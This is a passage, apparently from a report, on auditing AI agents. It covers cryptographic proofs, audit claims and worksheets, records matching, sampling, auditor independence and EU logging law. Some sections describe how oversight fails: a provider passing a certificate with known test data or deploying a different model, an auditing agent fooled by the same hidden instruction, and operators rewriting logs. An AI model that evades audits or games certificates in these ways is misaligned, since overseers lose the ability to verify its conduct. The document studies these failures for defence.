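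1. The authority publishes a commitment to y before it receives any returns.
2. The taxpayer sends x.
3. The authority computes z = f(x, y). It sends z to the taxpayer, along with the random numbers that open its commitments to x and z.
4. The authority adds its commitments to x, y and z to a public log, with a zero-knowledge proof that the values inside them satisfy z = f(x, y).
5. The taxpayer checks the proof, opens the commitments to x and z, and confirms that the commitment to y is the one published at the start.

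If the authority committed to a threshold of $60,000, it cannot apply $40,000 to one person it dislikes, because it could not produce a valid proof. The taxpayer can check the proof without learning the threshold.

### A false accusation and its repair

Kroll's analysis was informal and considered only how to hold the authority to account. A later analysis showed that a taxpayer could falsely accuse the authority. Suppose someone reports an income of $75,000, and the authority selects the return for scrutiny. The taxpayer claims to have reported $45,000 and accuses the authority of changing the figure. The authority made the commitment to x alone, so it has nothing from the taxpayer to disprove the claim.

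Künnemann and colleagues repair this by having the taxpayer make and sign a separate commitment to x. If the dispute reaches a judge, that commitment opens only to $75,000. The authority also signs its reply, so the taxpayer cannot invent one. Alternatively, the taxpayer can make the commitment used in the zero-knowledge proof, so no separate commitment is needed. Software verified that both versions identify whoever caused a violation, taking about two hours for the first and half an hour for the second.

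Even with the repaired protocol, a judge may need another way to find out the correct result if someone has corrupted the log. The authority can also stall by never finishing the process. Künnemann and colleagues left out random choices to keep their model simple, so their verification does not cover a lender that reruns an AI model until it refuses the loan.

The protocol also relies on the people affected to check their own entries. A taxpayer under investigation has good reason to check, but a customer who receives a refund that no manager approved has no reason to. The shop's auditor would therefore still need the payment company's records to find refunds that are missing from the log.

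### What do such proofs cost for an AI model?

The procedure f can in principle be an AI model, but larger computations take more work to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that anyone can check a proof in milliseconds to seconds, and that producing the proof is the bottleneck. The figures below for the three small models come from *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), and those for the language model come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware differed, so only large differences between the figures are informative.

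| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one result | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on census data | 110 | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds |
| Small neural network for credit risk | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Image classifier | 3.5 million | 7.8 seconds | Not reported |
| Llama-2-7B, a language model | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

A proof for every decision is realistic for a lender with a small credit model. Proofs for ten thousand applications would take about two hours of computing. Proving a language model's answer is much harder because the model has to run again for each token it writes. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, after 23 days spent on the commitments.

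Faster methods have drawbacks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that commits to a run of the model in 5.8 milliseconds and takes 12.4 milliseconds to check. The proof covers only the values along a path through the network, and it reveals some of the model's weights, which a full zero-knowledge proof would keep secret. Scaramuzza and colleagues also measured a scheme that proves only a random sample of decisions. Proving one decision in a thousand cut the average time per decision for the logistic regression to about 1.5 milliseconds, but a customer whose decision fell outside the sample would have no proof.

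An organisation may not need to prove anything about its language model. The shop's policy concerns the amount of a refund and its approval, not how the agent decided to pay it. Checking those two facts takes very little computation, so proving that a refund satisfied the rule should also take little, even if the agent runs on an enormous model. A proof takes too much computation to be practical when the policy is about the model's computation, such as a requirement that an approved language model made the decision.

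Training is another such case. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists systems that can prove individual steps of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead certifies the outcome of training. It limits the computation needed by covering a single run of the model, however many steps the training took. In tests on synthetic inputs, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds to produce and under half a second to check.

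### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A proof can be mathematically sound and still mislead people about how a model behaves. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes that certify a secret model as accurate or fair. It shows that a dishonest provider who knew the test data in advance could get a certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored under 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, but it proved only how the model performed on the test data.

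Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For some of the six, the judgement is conditional because the papers suggested using public test data but did not fully specify the audit. Luck and colleagues recommend test data independent of both the model and its training data. One way to achieve this is for the auditor to choose fresh data only after the provider has committed to the model.

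The provider must also use the certified model afterwards. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that their proofs cover the model the provider committed to, which need not be the one running in production. A lender could pass an audit with one model and assess its customers with another. For a small credit model, the lender could be required to prove each live decision against the published commitment, which would prevent this. For a large language model, the lender would probably have to rely on secure hardware that reports which model is running, and the auditor would have to trust the hardware's maker.

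The proof also applies to a rounded version of the model, because the cryptography works with whole numbers. Rounding can change a result by about 0.1%, which could reverse the decision for an applicant right at the threshold. Errors in the input can matter far more. A proof that the lender correctly applied its approved model to an income of $80,000 is valid whether or not the applicant earns $80,000. Scaramuzza and colleagues leave the auditor to determine where the inputs came from and whether the lender proved what the regulation requires.

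## How is an audit run when the records may not settle the question?

An auditor can still examine an agent that ran without a policy checkpoint or a cryptographic proof, but only from whatever records exist. Those records may leave some questions open however well the auditor works, but the auditor can at least make sure everyone knows in advance what would count as an answer.

### Fixing the claim before reading the records

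Suppose an auditor reads the firm's logs first and finds the email of 6 March, which has a confirmation in the chat interface but no grant. The firm could then argue that "a person approves every external email" had only ever meant a click in the chat interface, and nothing in that sentence rules this out. Zhao therefore calls a claim "auditable" only if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

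- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule, which sets out what evidence leads to each verdict

A claim such as "our agent is safe" specifies none of these.

Zhao adapts the list from *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the assurance standard mentioned earlier, issued by the IAASB, an international board that writes standards for auditors. Before accepting a job, the auditor must establish that the criteria are suitable and expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If these conditions aren't met, the auditor must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The same applies if the client restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion. The auditor and client agree the terms in writing and need a reasonable justification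 to change them later. The auditor may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. These rules would make it hard for the firm to redefine approval after the email of 6 March came to light.

Zhao's worksheet for the firm's claim looks like this, in shortened form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "A person approves every external email" |
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a grant must name the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email leaves |
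| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's own log, the authorization server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log |
| Out of reach | What the approver understood or intended, and who is legally responsible |

Under the decision rule, the claim is contradicted if the records show that even one of these emails violated P-7. If the violation is a missing grant, the grant log must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported only if the evidence shows that the records captured every email in scope and that each one conformed to P-7. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

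The rewritten claim is narrower than the original sentence. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential document into the body of an email without breaking P-7. It also lets one approval cover several documents for the same recipient. A customer who had read only the original sentence would probably expect more, so the verdict should appear next to the rewritten claim. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) similarly call for public criteria and at least partial publication of the results, so that readers can see what the audited system was measured against. They propose this for their "criterion audit", which they model on financial auditing.

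Other common claims need different evidence, and Zhao lists what would stay out of reach for each:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records that identify the versions of the model, tool descriptions and approval controls | Whether the model's documentation covers the surrounding controls |
| "Every external action is logged" | A match, in both directions, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
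| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | A checkpoint that another party holds, and a record the agent does not write | Whether anyone could tamper with the log in future, and events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excess permissions" | The exact version tested, and results for each data source against a trivial baseline | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

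### Five states of the evidence

Zhao then works through the March claim under five states of the evidence, using invented records and no real agent.

| Evidence | Verdict on the email | March claim, on this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | No email to judge | Undecidable |
| Three records that agree | Complied | Undecidable |
| A confirmation without a grant | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
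| A lost grant log | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| A signed log and an extra email | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The configuration includes an approval step, but like the agent's permissions, discussed earlier, this does not show what happened in March.

The email of 4 March complied because a signed-in user had already approved a matching grant. The agent, the authorization server, and the mail gateway each wrote some of the records behind this finding, and the gateway computed the attachment's fingerprint itself. The finding covers only that email, so the auditor would have to check every other delivery in March the same way before calling the claim supported.

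The only evidence of approval for the 6 March email is a confirmation logged by the agent's own chat interface. A draft internet standard on identity for AI agents, which Zhao uses as a reference point, states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The server's log is complete and contains no grant for the email, so the email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may still have wanted to send it, because someone can sincerely click to confirm without a grant being issued.

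In the next state, the agent's log lists an email but no grant for it, and the entry lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The authorization server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. A grant may never have been approved, or its record may have disappeared with the rest, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao has the auditor report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the email. A backup of the log might still settle whether the email complied.

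The last state is the extra email described earlier, which appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log. It stays undecidable because the auditor can't establish that the agent sent it.

If all this evidence came from the same audit, the report would state that one email contradicts the claim and that two others remain unresolved. The IAASB standard similarly requires that when an auditor finds a known misstatement and a gap in the evidence, the report describe both.

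Zhao has not tested whether auditors who use the worksheet reach the right verdicts. The paper proposes testing this by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, counting the correct verdicts and the false findings of violation, and timing each check.

### Who recorded the approval, and of what?

The emails of 4 and 6 March both had some kind of approval, but only one approval appeared in a record that the agent's team did not write. Zhao's **Corollary 2** generalizes this difference. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If the independent records lack such an approval for even one action, a sound rule never returns *supported*.

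The proof is like the one for omitted actions, except that the two histories with identical records differ in whether anyone gave the approval. The audited party's log can be the same in both because Zhao's assumptions rule out invented actions but not invented approvals.

An approval fails this condition if it appears only in the agent's own log, as with the click of 6 March, or if an independent record of it leaves out a value that matters. For example, if the shop's ticketing system recorded a manager's approval of refund 4417 but not the amount, the ticket would not show whether the manager had agreed to $250 or $25.

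One objection is that asking people to approve every action separately will make them careless. Zhao answers with the batch grant that P-7 allows, in which a person approves several named documents for one recipient at once. An auditor can still check each attachment against the list. Batch grants reduce clicks, but an approver may read a list of thirty documents no more carefully than thirty separate requests.

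### Matching the records in both directions

An auditor who started from the agent's log would have found a delivery for each of the three entries and missed the extra email. The auditor therefore has to match the records in both directions to test occurrence and completeness.

The March claim also involves grants, so the auditor has more than two lists to match:

| Start from | Look for | If nothing matches |
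|---|---|---|
| An entry in the agent's log | A delivery at the gateway | The email may have failed, or the entry may be false |
| A delivery at the gateway | An entry in the agent's log | The agent bypassed its log, the log lost the entry, or someone else used the account |
| A delivery at the gateway | An earlier grant for the same recipient and attachment | The email violated P-7, if the agent sent it and the grant log is complete |
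| A grant | A delivery at the gateway | Someone approved an email that never left, which breaks no rule |

The matching depends on details the systems' designers had to get right beforehand. Without a shared identifier, two emails to the same lawyer with the same attachment are hard to tell apart. The clocks also have to agree. On 4 March the server recorded the approval only four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery, so a clock error of five seconds could make the two events appear in the wrong order and lead the auditor to misjudge whether the approval came in time.

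When two sources conflict, the IAASB requires the auditor to determine what further checks would resolve the conflict and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. One email missing from the agent's log may be an isolated accident. But if the log omits every email the agent sends through a certain tool, the auditor can't rely on the log to check emails sent that way.

### How much can a sample show?

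A program can match every email to a grant if the records are in good order. Sampling is more useful when each item needs a person's attention, such as reading emails to judge whether they disclose identifying information. The basic calculation is simple. If 5% of all emails broke the rule, the probability that a random sample of 59 would contain no violation is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485, or just under 5%

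An auditor who reads 59 randomly chosen emails and finds that all of them conform can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the emails violate the rule. Lowering that limit to 1% with the same confidence takes 299 emails, all conforming, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

The shop paid 600 refunds above $100, so "fewer than 5%" could still include two dozen unapproved refunds. A sample of 59 with no exceptions would therefore not support the claim that a manager approved all 600.

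If one of the 59 refunds has no surviving approval record, a cautious auditor would count it as a possible violation. Replacing such refunds with others would remove the ones with missing records from the sample, and violations may be more common among those. An auditor who wants to reach the same conclusion while allowing for one such exception has to plan for a sample of 93 instead of 59.

The result also applies only to the list from which the auditor drew the sample. Suppose the agent's log lists 1,000 emails in a month, but the gateway delivered 1,100 from the agent. Even a perfect sample from the log supports a conclusion about only those 1,000. If all 100 unlogged emails broke the rule, the true violation rate would be at least 9%, even if every logged email conformed. Drawing the sample from the gateway's list would avoid this problem.

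Professional auditors usually allow for errors too small to matter. Under IAASB's standard, a favourable conclusion means that something is correct "in all material respects". Zhao's decision rule has no such allowance, so one bad email out of 10,000 contradicts the claim. A firm that expects occasional errors should put a limit in the claim, such as "at least 99% of external emails", before the audit starts.

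Readers should also check which level of assurance a report offers. In a "limited assurance" engagement, the auditor does less work and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material error. If nothing did, the value of that result depends on what the auditor's checks could have found, just as the value of a detector's silence depends on what it can detect.

### How independent is the auditor?

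An auditor's own position can make a finding less reliable. Lam and colleagues define independence as having no contract with the audited organisation, or having rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest if that organisation pays the fee. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is no longer enough when AI agents help to carry out audits and when most of the evidence comes from the system under audit. They grade independence from 0 to 3 on three separate axes:

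| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal: who controls the auditor? | The agent or its operators review themselves | A second team in the same organisation | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| Substrate: what do the agent and the auditor's AI share? | Model, tools and hosting | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | At most a cloud provider | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data |
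| Evidence: who could have altered it? | The agent | The operator or the provider | Nobody unnoticed, once an outsider has witnessed the signed records | Nobody unnoticed even before then, because secure hardware vouches for the code that wrote the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own account of events, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, and the audit gets a 0. If a vendor refuses to disclose which model it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. An AI system may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person has to issue the opinion.

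In the March case, Zhao treats the mail gateway and the authorization server as independent because other teams run them, but those teams work for the same firm. The evidence would therefore score only 1 on the evidence axis unless an outside party had witnessed both logs.

The substrate axis is the least familiar. If a hidden instruction in an invoice fools a purchasing agent, it may well fool an auditing agent that runs on the same model. Adding more auditing agents helps less than one might expect. If n auditors each have a correlation of ρ with one another in what they miss, they are worth this many independent auditors:

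n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families together counted as about two independent votes, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring generated text rather than auditing, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The paper's most striking number is that a conventional internal audit of an agent would find and report just 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is the output of a model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and nobody measured it in a real audit. It applies to an internal team that uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. They assume that the second agent shares the cause of 90% of the first agent's misses, so it catches only 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. They also assume that the team reports 60% of what the second agent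 catches:

0.6 × 9.9% ≈ 5.9%

Under other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human team might find through its own tests. The same audit detects none of the faults in two other classes, such as an operator rewriting the log afterwards. That zero detection rate follows from the assumption that such faults leave no trace in a log the operator can rewrite, so it doesn't depend on the two chosen percentages.

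The comparisons between audits are more useful than the individual percentages. In this model, hiring an outside firm does little good if the firm uses the agent's own AI model family. Even with tamper-evident records, such a firm finds and reports 8.9% of faults in the class it handles worst. An internal team with different technology and hardware-backed records finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a more pessimistic assumption about its technology.

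The lowest-grade rule is a sensible warning but a crude way to rank audits. That internal team gets an overall grade of 1, yet it outperforms an audit with a 2 on every axis, which reaches 45.8%. Averaging the grades would be worse, because the average overstates audit quality in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, while the lowest grade overstates it in 27%. Ghanem and Al-Bander require the report to give all three grades, which lets readers see where the audit is weak.

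Independence also affects how an auditor should collect evidence. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the organisation tests itself and the auditor reviews the results. They base their procedures on indirect verification, partly because auditors who do the testing may lose the independence needed to judge it. This approach makes sense for a bias test but is risky for a claim about everything an agent did. If the organisation chooses which records to submit, the auditor has no protection against omissions and should at least get the gateway's list directly from the system that holds it.

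### Can anyone fill the gaps afterwards?

Sometimes the logs are gone or were never attached to the text. A report by several agents may be pasted into an email with nothing to show which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called implicit execution tracing that can recover some of this information. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it chooses, leaving a pattern a reader would not notice. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes.

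The researchers tested the method on conversations among four to six agents. It assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models given only the text correctly assigned less than a third, and the best existing watermarking methods, which also hide a signal in the text, correctly assigned between 74% and 84%. The method also recovered most of the order in which agents followed one another in the final text.

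Finding out which agent caused a failure was much harder. With the agents' names removed from the transcripts, three diagnostic methods identified the responsible agent in 0% to 4.2% of cases. Tracing raised this to between 21.5% and 24.5%, but the methods were still wrong more than three times out of four. Even with the names left in, the same methods were right only 35% to 54% of the time, so missing names explain only part of the difficulty.

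An organisation has to install the method before the agents write anything, because it can't help with text written before the keys were in use. The researchers assume that the agents are honest, and they did not test the method against anyone trying to remove or forge the signals. Heavy rewriting also gradually erases the signals.

Tracing identifies who wrote a text, but it can't establish whether a decision followed policy, because a policy like P-7 depends on facts that the text doesn't contain. Knowing which agent wrote the second paragraph of an email does not show whether a person approved the recipient. *Auditable Agents*, in which Nian and colleagues report the same results, states that tracing can neither check policies nor repair tampered records. Tracing might provide a clue about the extra email in March if the text carried the agent's signal. But a person could have copied the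 agent's text and sent it, and the tests did not cover text that people had written.

People can also try to fill a gap from memory. Suppose the employee whose grant record disappeared writes a note in April saying they approved the email. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, warns that a record written after the event may be accurate, but a reader cannot distinguish it from a rationalisation. Brandes takes this from US administrative law, under which a court judges an agency on the reasons it gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those reasons but may not add new ones. By that standard, the note could explain an approval already in the records, but it would be poor evidence that the approval took place.

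There is some reason to suspect that records may be false. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who had noticed an effect on their organisation called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. Checking a record's format does not help much. Brandes's own format checker accepted a record whose claim, rule and scope were all blank, and a false record would pass every check in the paper.

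### Who bears the doubt when the records are silent?

Some emails may still be undecidable after the audit. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty and whether silence should ever count as a violation, but leaves both questions to the reader. A verdict of "undecidable" can favour whoever controls the records, because if it has no consequences, a firm whose logs would reveal a violation is better off losing them.

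Auditors can withhold a favourable conclusion when evidence is missing, without treating the gap as proof of wrongdoing. Under the IAASB standard, an auditor who can't get enough evidence cannot give a clean opinion if the gap could matter. For a limited gap, such as one lost hour of grants, the auditor can give a favourable conclusion "except for" that hour. If the gap affects the whole subject, as it would if the agent's own log were the only record, the auditor must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw. The audited firm then has no favourable report to show its customers.

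*An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that puts the burden of proof on the party under audit. Its "agents" can be people or programs that share data under written policies. Nothing stops an agent from breaking a policy, but an authority may later require it to produce a formal proof that the policy allowed what it did. Software then checks the proof.

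The agent's log determines what its proof may use in an audit. When an agent acts, it can log the action together with certified facts about the circumstances and any obligations that came with the permission, such as a payment. If it logged nothing, it may still offer a proof, but the proof can't rely on such facts or obligations. In one of the paper's examples, a policy allows an action only between 4 p.m. and 4:30 p.m. on a certain day. Suppose an agent acts at 4:10 p.m. that day but doesn't log the action. It has complied with the policy, but it can't prove this later and fails the audit.

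An honest agent can protect itself by checking before each action that it can construct the proof, then carrying out any obligations and logging whatever the proof requires. Cederquist and colleagues show that an agent that always does this passes every audit, whoever conducts it and whatever evidence they hold. This is the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the agent, because an honest agent can always avoid failing.

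This approach would pass the shop's 9,400 refunds of $100 or less, which need no approval, and fail any of the 600 larger refunds for which the shop could not produce a record of approval. Under Zhao's rule, a larger refund without that record would be undecidable unless the approval records were complete. A report can state both verdicts without contradiction, because "undecidable" means that the auditor doesn't know whether a manager approved the refund, while "failed" means that the shop has not shown that one did.

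The guarantee depends on secure logging, which Cederquist and colleagues assume, but in March a storage migration destroyed a log that the authorization server kept. Failing the email would penalise the agent's team for another team's accident. Putting the burden on the audited party doesn't solve the problem of omissions, because the authority can demand a justification only for actions it knows about, and an agent that hides an action completely never has to explain it. Somebody would have to show that the agent had sent the extra email before the authority could ask the agent to justify it.

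One reasonable approach is to count the doubt against whoever could most easily have kept the record. The firm chose the authorization server, could have backed up its log, and benefits from the claim that a person approves every email. A customer whose document went to the wrong address had no control over the server or its log. The firm should therefore lose the right to make that claim for the lost hour, though nobody should report that it broke P-7. The employee whose account appears on the email had no control over the server either, so the missing log shouldn't count as evidence against them.

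Whatever the firm and the auditor choose, the worksheet is the right place to record it. If they agree beforehand that a missing grant record will count against the firm for payments but not for routine emails, neither can change the rule after seeing which records are missing.

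## Would meeting the current logging laws and standards answer the auditor?

An auditor and a firm can fill in their own worksheet, but they would have less to argue about if a law or standard had already settled its contents. Zhao's conditions for an auditable claim can be used to check whether each law or standard identifies the policy, the records, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from them. Zhao compared common claims with guidance current in September 2026. None of the documents Zhao could read specifies which records would settle a particular claim.

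### When the European duties begin

The European Union's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants. Annex I covers AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The lender's model from the earlier example would probably fall under Annex III. The shop's refund agent and the firm's document agent probably would not be high-risk, so these logging duties would not apply.

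*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up national authorities. Many guides still give 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

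Some systems may never have to comply. If a company put the first unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply to that type and model only once its design changes significantly. A private lender could still be using a credit model in 2030 that came onto the market in November 2027 and hasn't changed since, with no duty under the Act to log its decisions. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For Annex I products, the Commission may also limit some duties, including record-keeping, where other product laws give equal protection. An auditor should find out when the system first came onto the market before treating a missing log as a breach.

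### What the AI Act requires a log to contain

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the Act sets for these logs. The logs must help identify situations where the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also support monitoring by the provider, the company that put the system on the market, and let the deployer, the organisation using the system, monitor how it operates.

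None of these purposes is to check a decision against the deployer's own policy. If the lender requires a member of staff to review every refusal before it goes out, a log could serve all three purposes without recording whether that review took place. The Act also expects the system to generate the log automatically, so part of the system under audit usually writes the log. Zhao proves that such a log cannot on its own support a claim about every decision, because it cannot show that nothing was left out.

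The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the log must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Under Article 14, a deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Since the log must identify the verifiers, an auditor can use it to check whether the deployer followed this rule. If police acted on a match and an accurate log lists only one verifier, the auditor has good grounds for finding a violation, unless an exception applies.

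Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If someone is rejected for a job in January 2028 and complains in September, the employer might have lawfully deleted the log. Lenders that are regulated financial institutions keep these logs under financial services law instead, which may require a longer period. Because the duty covers only logs under a provider's or deployer's control, a deployer whose vendor hosts the system may hold no logs itself.

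Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias. A log of their approval clicks does not show that they can do either, for the reasons given earlier.

The 2026 amendments make some records easier to obtain. They give the EU's AI Office power over certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order access and explanations, copy records during an inspection, and require a company to retain data. These powers would help an investigator whose main problem is an uncooperative company, but not if the company never recorded the field the investigator needs.

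### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out how to log AI systems, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act. If the Official Journal cites the European standard, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

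When Zhao checked in September 2026, the international standard was still a final draft and the European one was still under approval. The European standard's catalogue listing gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, comes close to a decision rule. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Because this tests the product, the system passes if the lender uses the approved version of its credit model, and only to assess credit, even if staff skipped every review that the lender's policy requires.

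Other parts of the draft would help an auditor more. It counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, so a provider could have the system record when a refusal goes out without a review. That entry would be much better evidence than a gap in the log. For hazards that could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take far longer than six months.

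The European draft defines "integrity" as accuracy and completeness, whereas many vendors use the word for a log that nobody has altered. A valid hash chain would therefore not establish integrity in the draft's sense.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lets each organisation choose which events to log, but the choice must depend on risk, and the technical documentation must explain and justify it. This would help an auditor interpret a search that finds nothing, because the documentation should show whether the event was supposed to be logged. The draft also permits logging components either inside or outside the AI system, so a firm could comply by keeping an independent record or by keeping only the agent's own log.

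VDE's summary of the same draft lists the information that logs must capture. Most of it concerns errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalations. The rest includes times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Engineers could use these fields to diagnose a failure, but an unapproved $250 refund can go through without causing an error. The summary doesn't list the approver's name or the policy version.

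The 2025 draft defines an audit as gathering evidence and determining how far it meets the "audit criteria". The draft does not include those criteria, so an organisation that follows it still has to supply its own policy.

### Drafts written for models and agents

Zhao examines two drafts that NIST published in mid-2026. AI 300-1 provides templates for documenting datasets and models, but leaves entire systems to future work. The templates have no field for an approval step, because that step belongs to the system around the model. AI 200-2 is a framework for evaluating AI systems. An evaluation can show how well an agent performs on a test, but not whether the email of 6 March had a grant.

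*AI Identity Management System*, or AIMS, deals more directly with an agent's authority to act. IDPro's *Assembly Required* describes AIMS as an effort to combine existing identity standards instead of inventing new ones. AIMS began as a personal draft and had become an IETF working-group draft by September 2026. It is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

Under AIMS, audit records must be tamper-evident, and policies should be versioned and reviewable. Each deployment sets its own policy and compliance criteria, which makes sense because only the firm can decide what its agent may send. The weakness is that AIMS's minimum set of seven audit fields includes the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient.

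With only those fields, an auditor checking an email under P-7 would need the mail gateway's record to match the agent's request to a grant. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a list of security risks published in December 2025, does recommend logging these arguments. A firm that followed both documents would have a more useful log than one that followed AIMS alone.

Several individuals have submitted drafts that go further. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record containing a cryptographic commitment to the exact request sent after authorization. If someone later changed the recipient, the request would no longer match the commitment. An auditor would still need a copy of the request to see who the recipient was. The draft was due to expire on 15 November 2026.

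*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with twelve mandatory fields, including one for whether the record was made before, during or after the action. The previous version had no such field, and Sharif acknowledges that a log written entirely after the actions could satisfy that version without showing that any policy check had prevented an action. For Annex III systems, the new version requires a record of the authorization decision before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message.

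Sharif's format also requires the record to identify its writer whenever that is not the agent. None of the other documents is as clear about authorship. But an agent that writes its own records could label a late record as early. Comparing an outside timestamp with the time the gateway delivered the email would help the auditor detect this, though the format makes outside timestamps optional. The format also has no general field for the policy version.

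This draft is not a reliable source for a firm's legal deadlines. It is dated 19 August 2026, almost four weeks after the Official Journal published the new dates, but it still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Act fully applies. It also states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, when that paragraph lists the three purposes.

Another IETF draft would require an independent party to hold records that reveal omissions and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. This is close to what Zhao's proof requires. But it is difficult to find a party that sees every action, and a custodian can't reveal that an action was left out if it never learned of the action.

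### Audits of developers in the United States

Two American initiatives call for audits as well as records. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, starting in 2028. Under a voluntary White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

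Both apply to developers and their procedures. An auditor might find that a developer has a sound safety process and follows it, but that would not show whether a manager approved a particular refund at a shop using the developer's model. The audits could help indirectly if they tested how reliably the developer keeps its copies of model calls, because an auditor could compare those copies with a customer's records.

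### The instruments compared

A dash means that the instrument does not deal with single decisions.

| Instrument | Status | Policy | Records | Writer | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | Events relevant to three purposes | The system itself | None |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Law, applies from December 2027 | Two people must confirm a match | Times, database, matched input, verifiers | The system itself | Follows from the two-person rule |
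| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, under approval in September 2026 | The product's intended purpose | Events chosen by risk | The system itself | For the product only |
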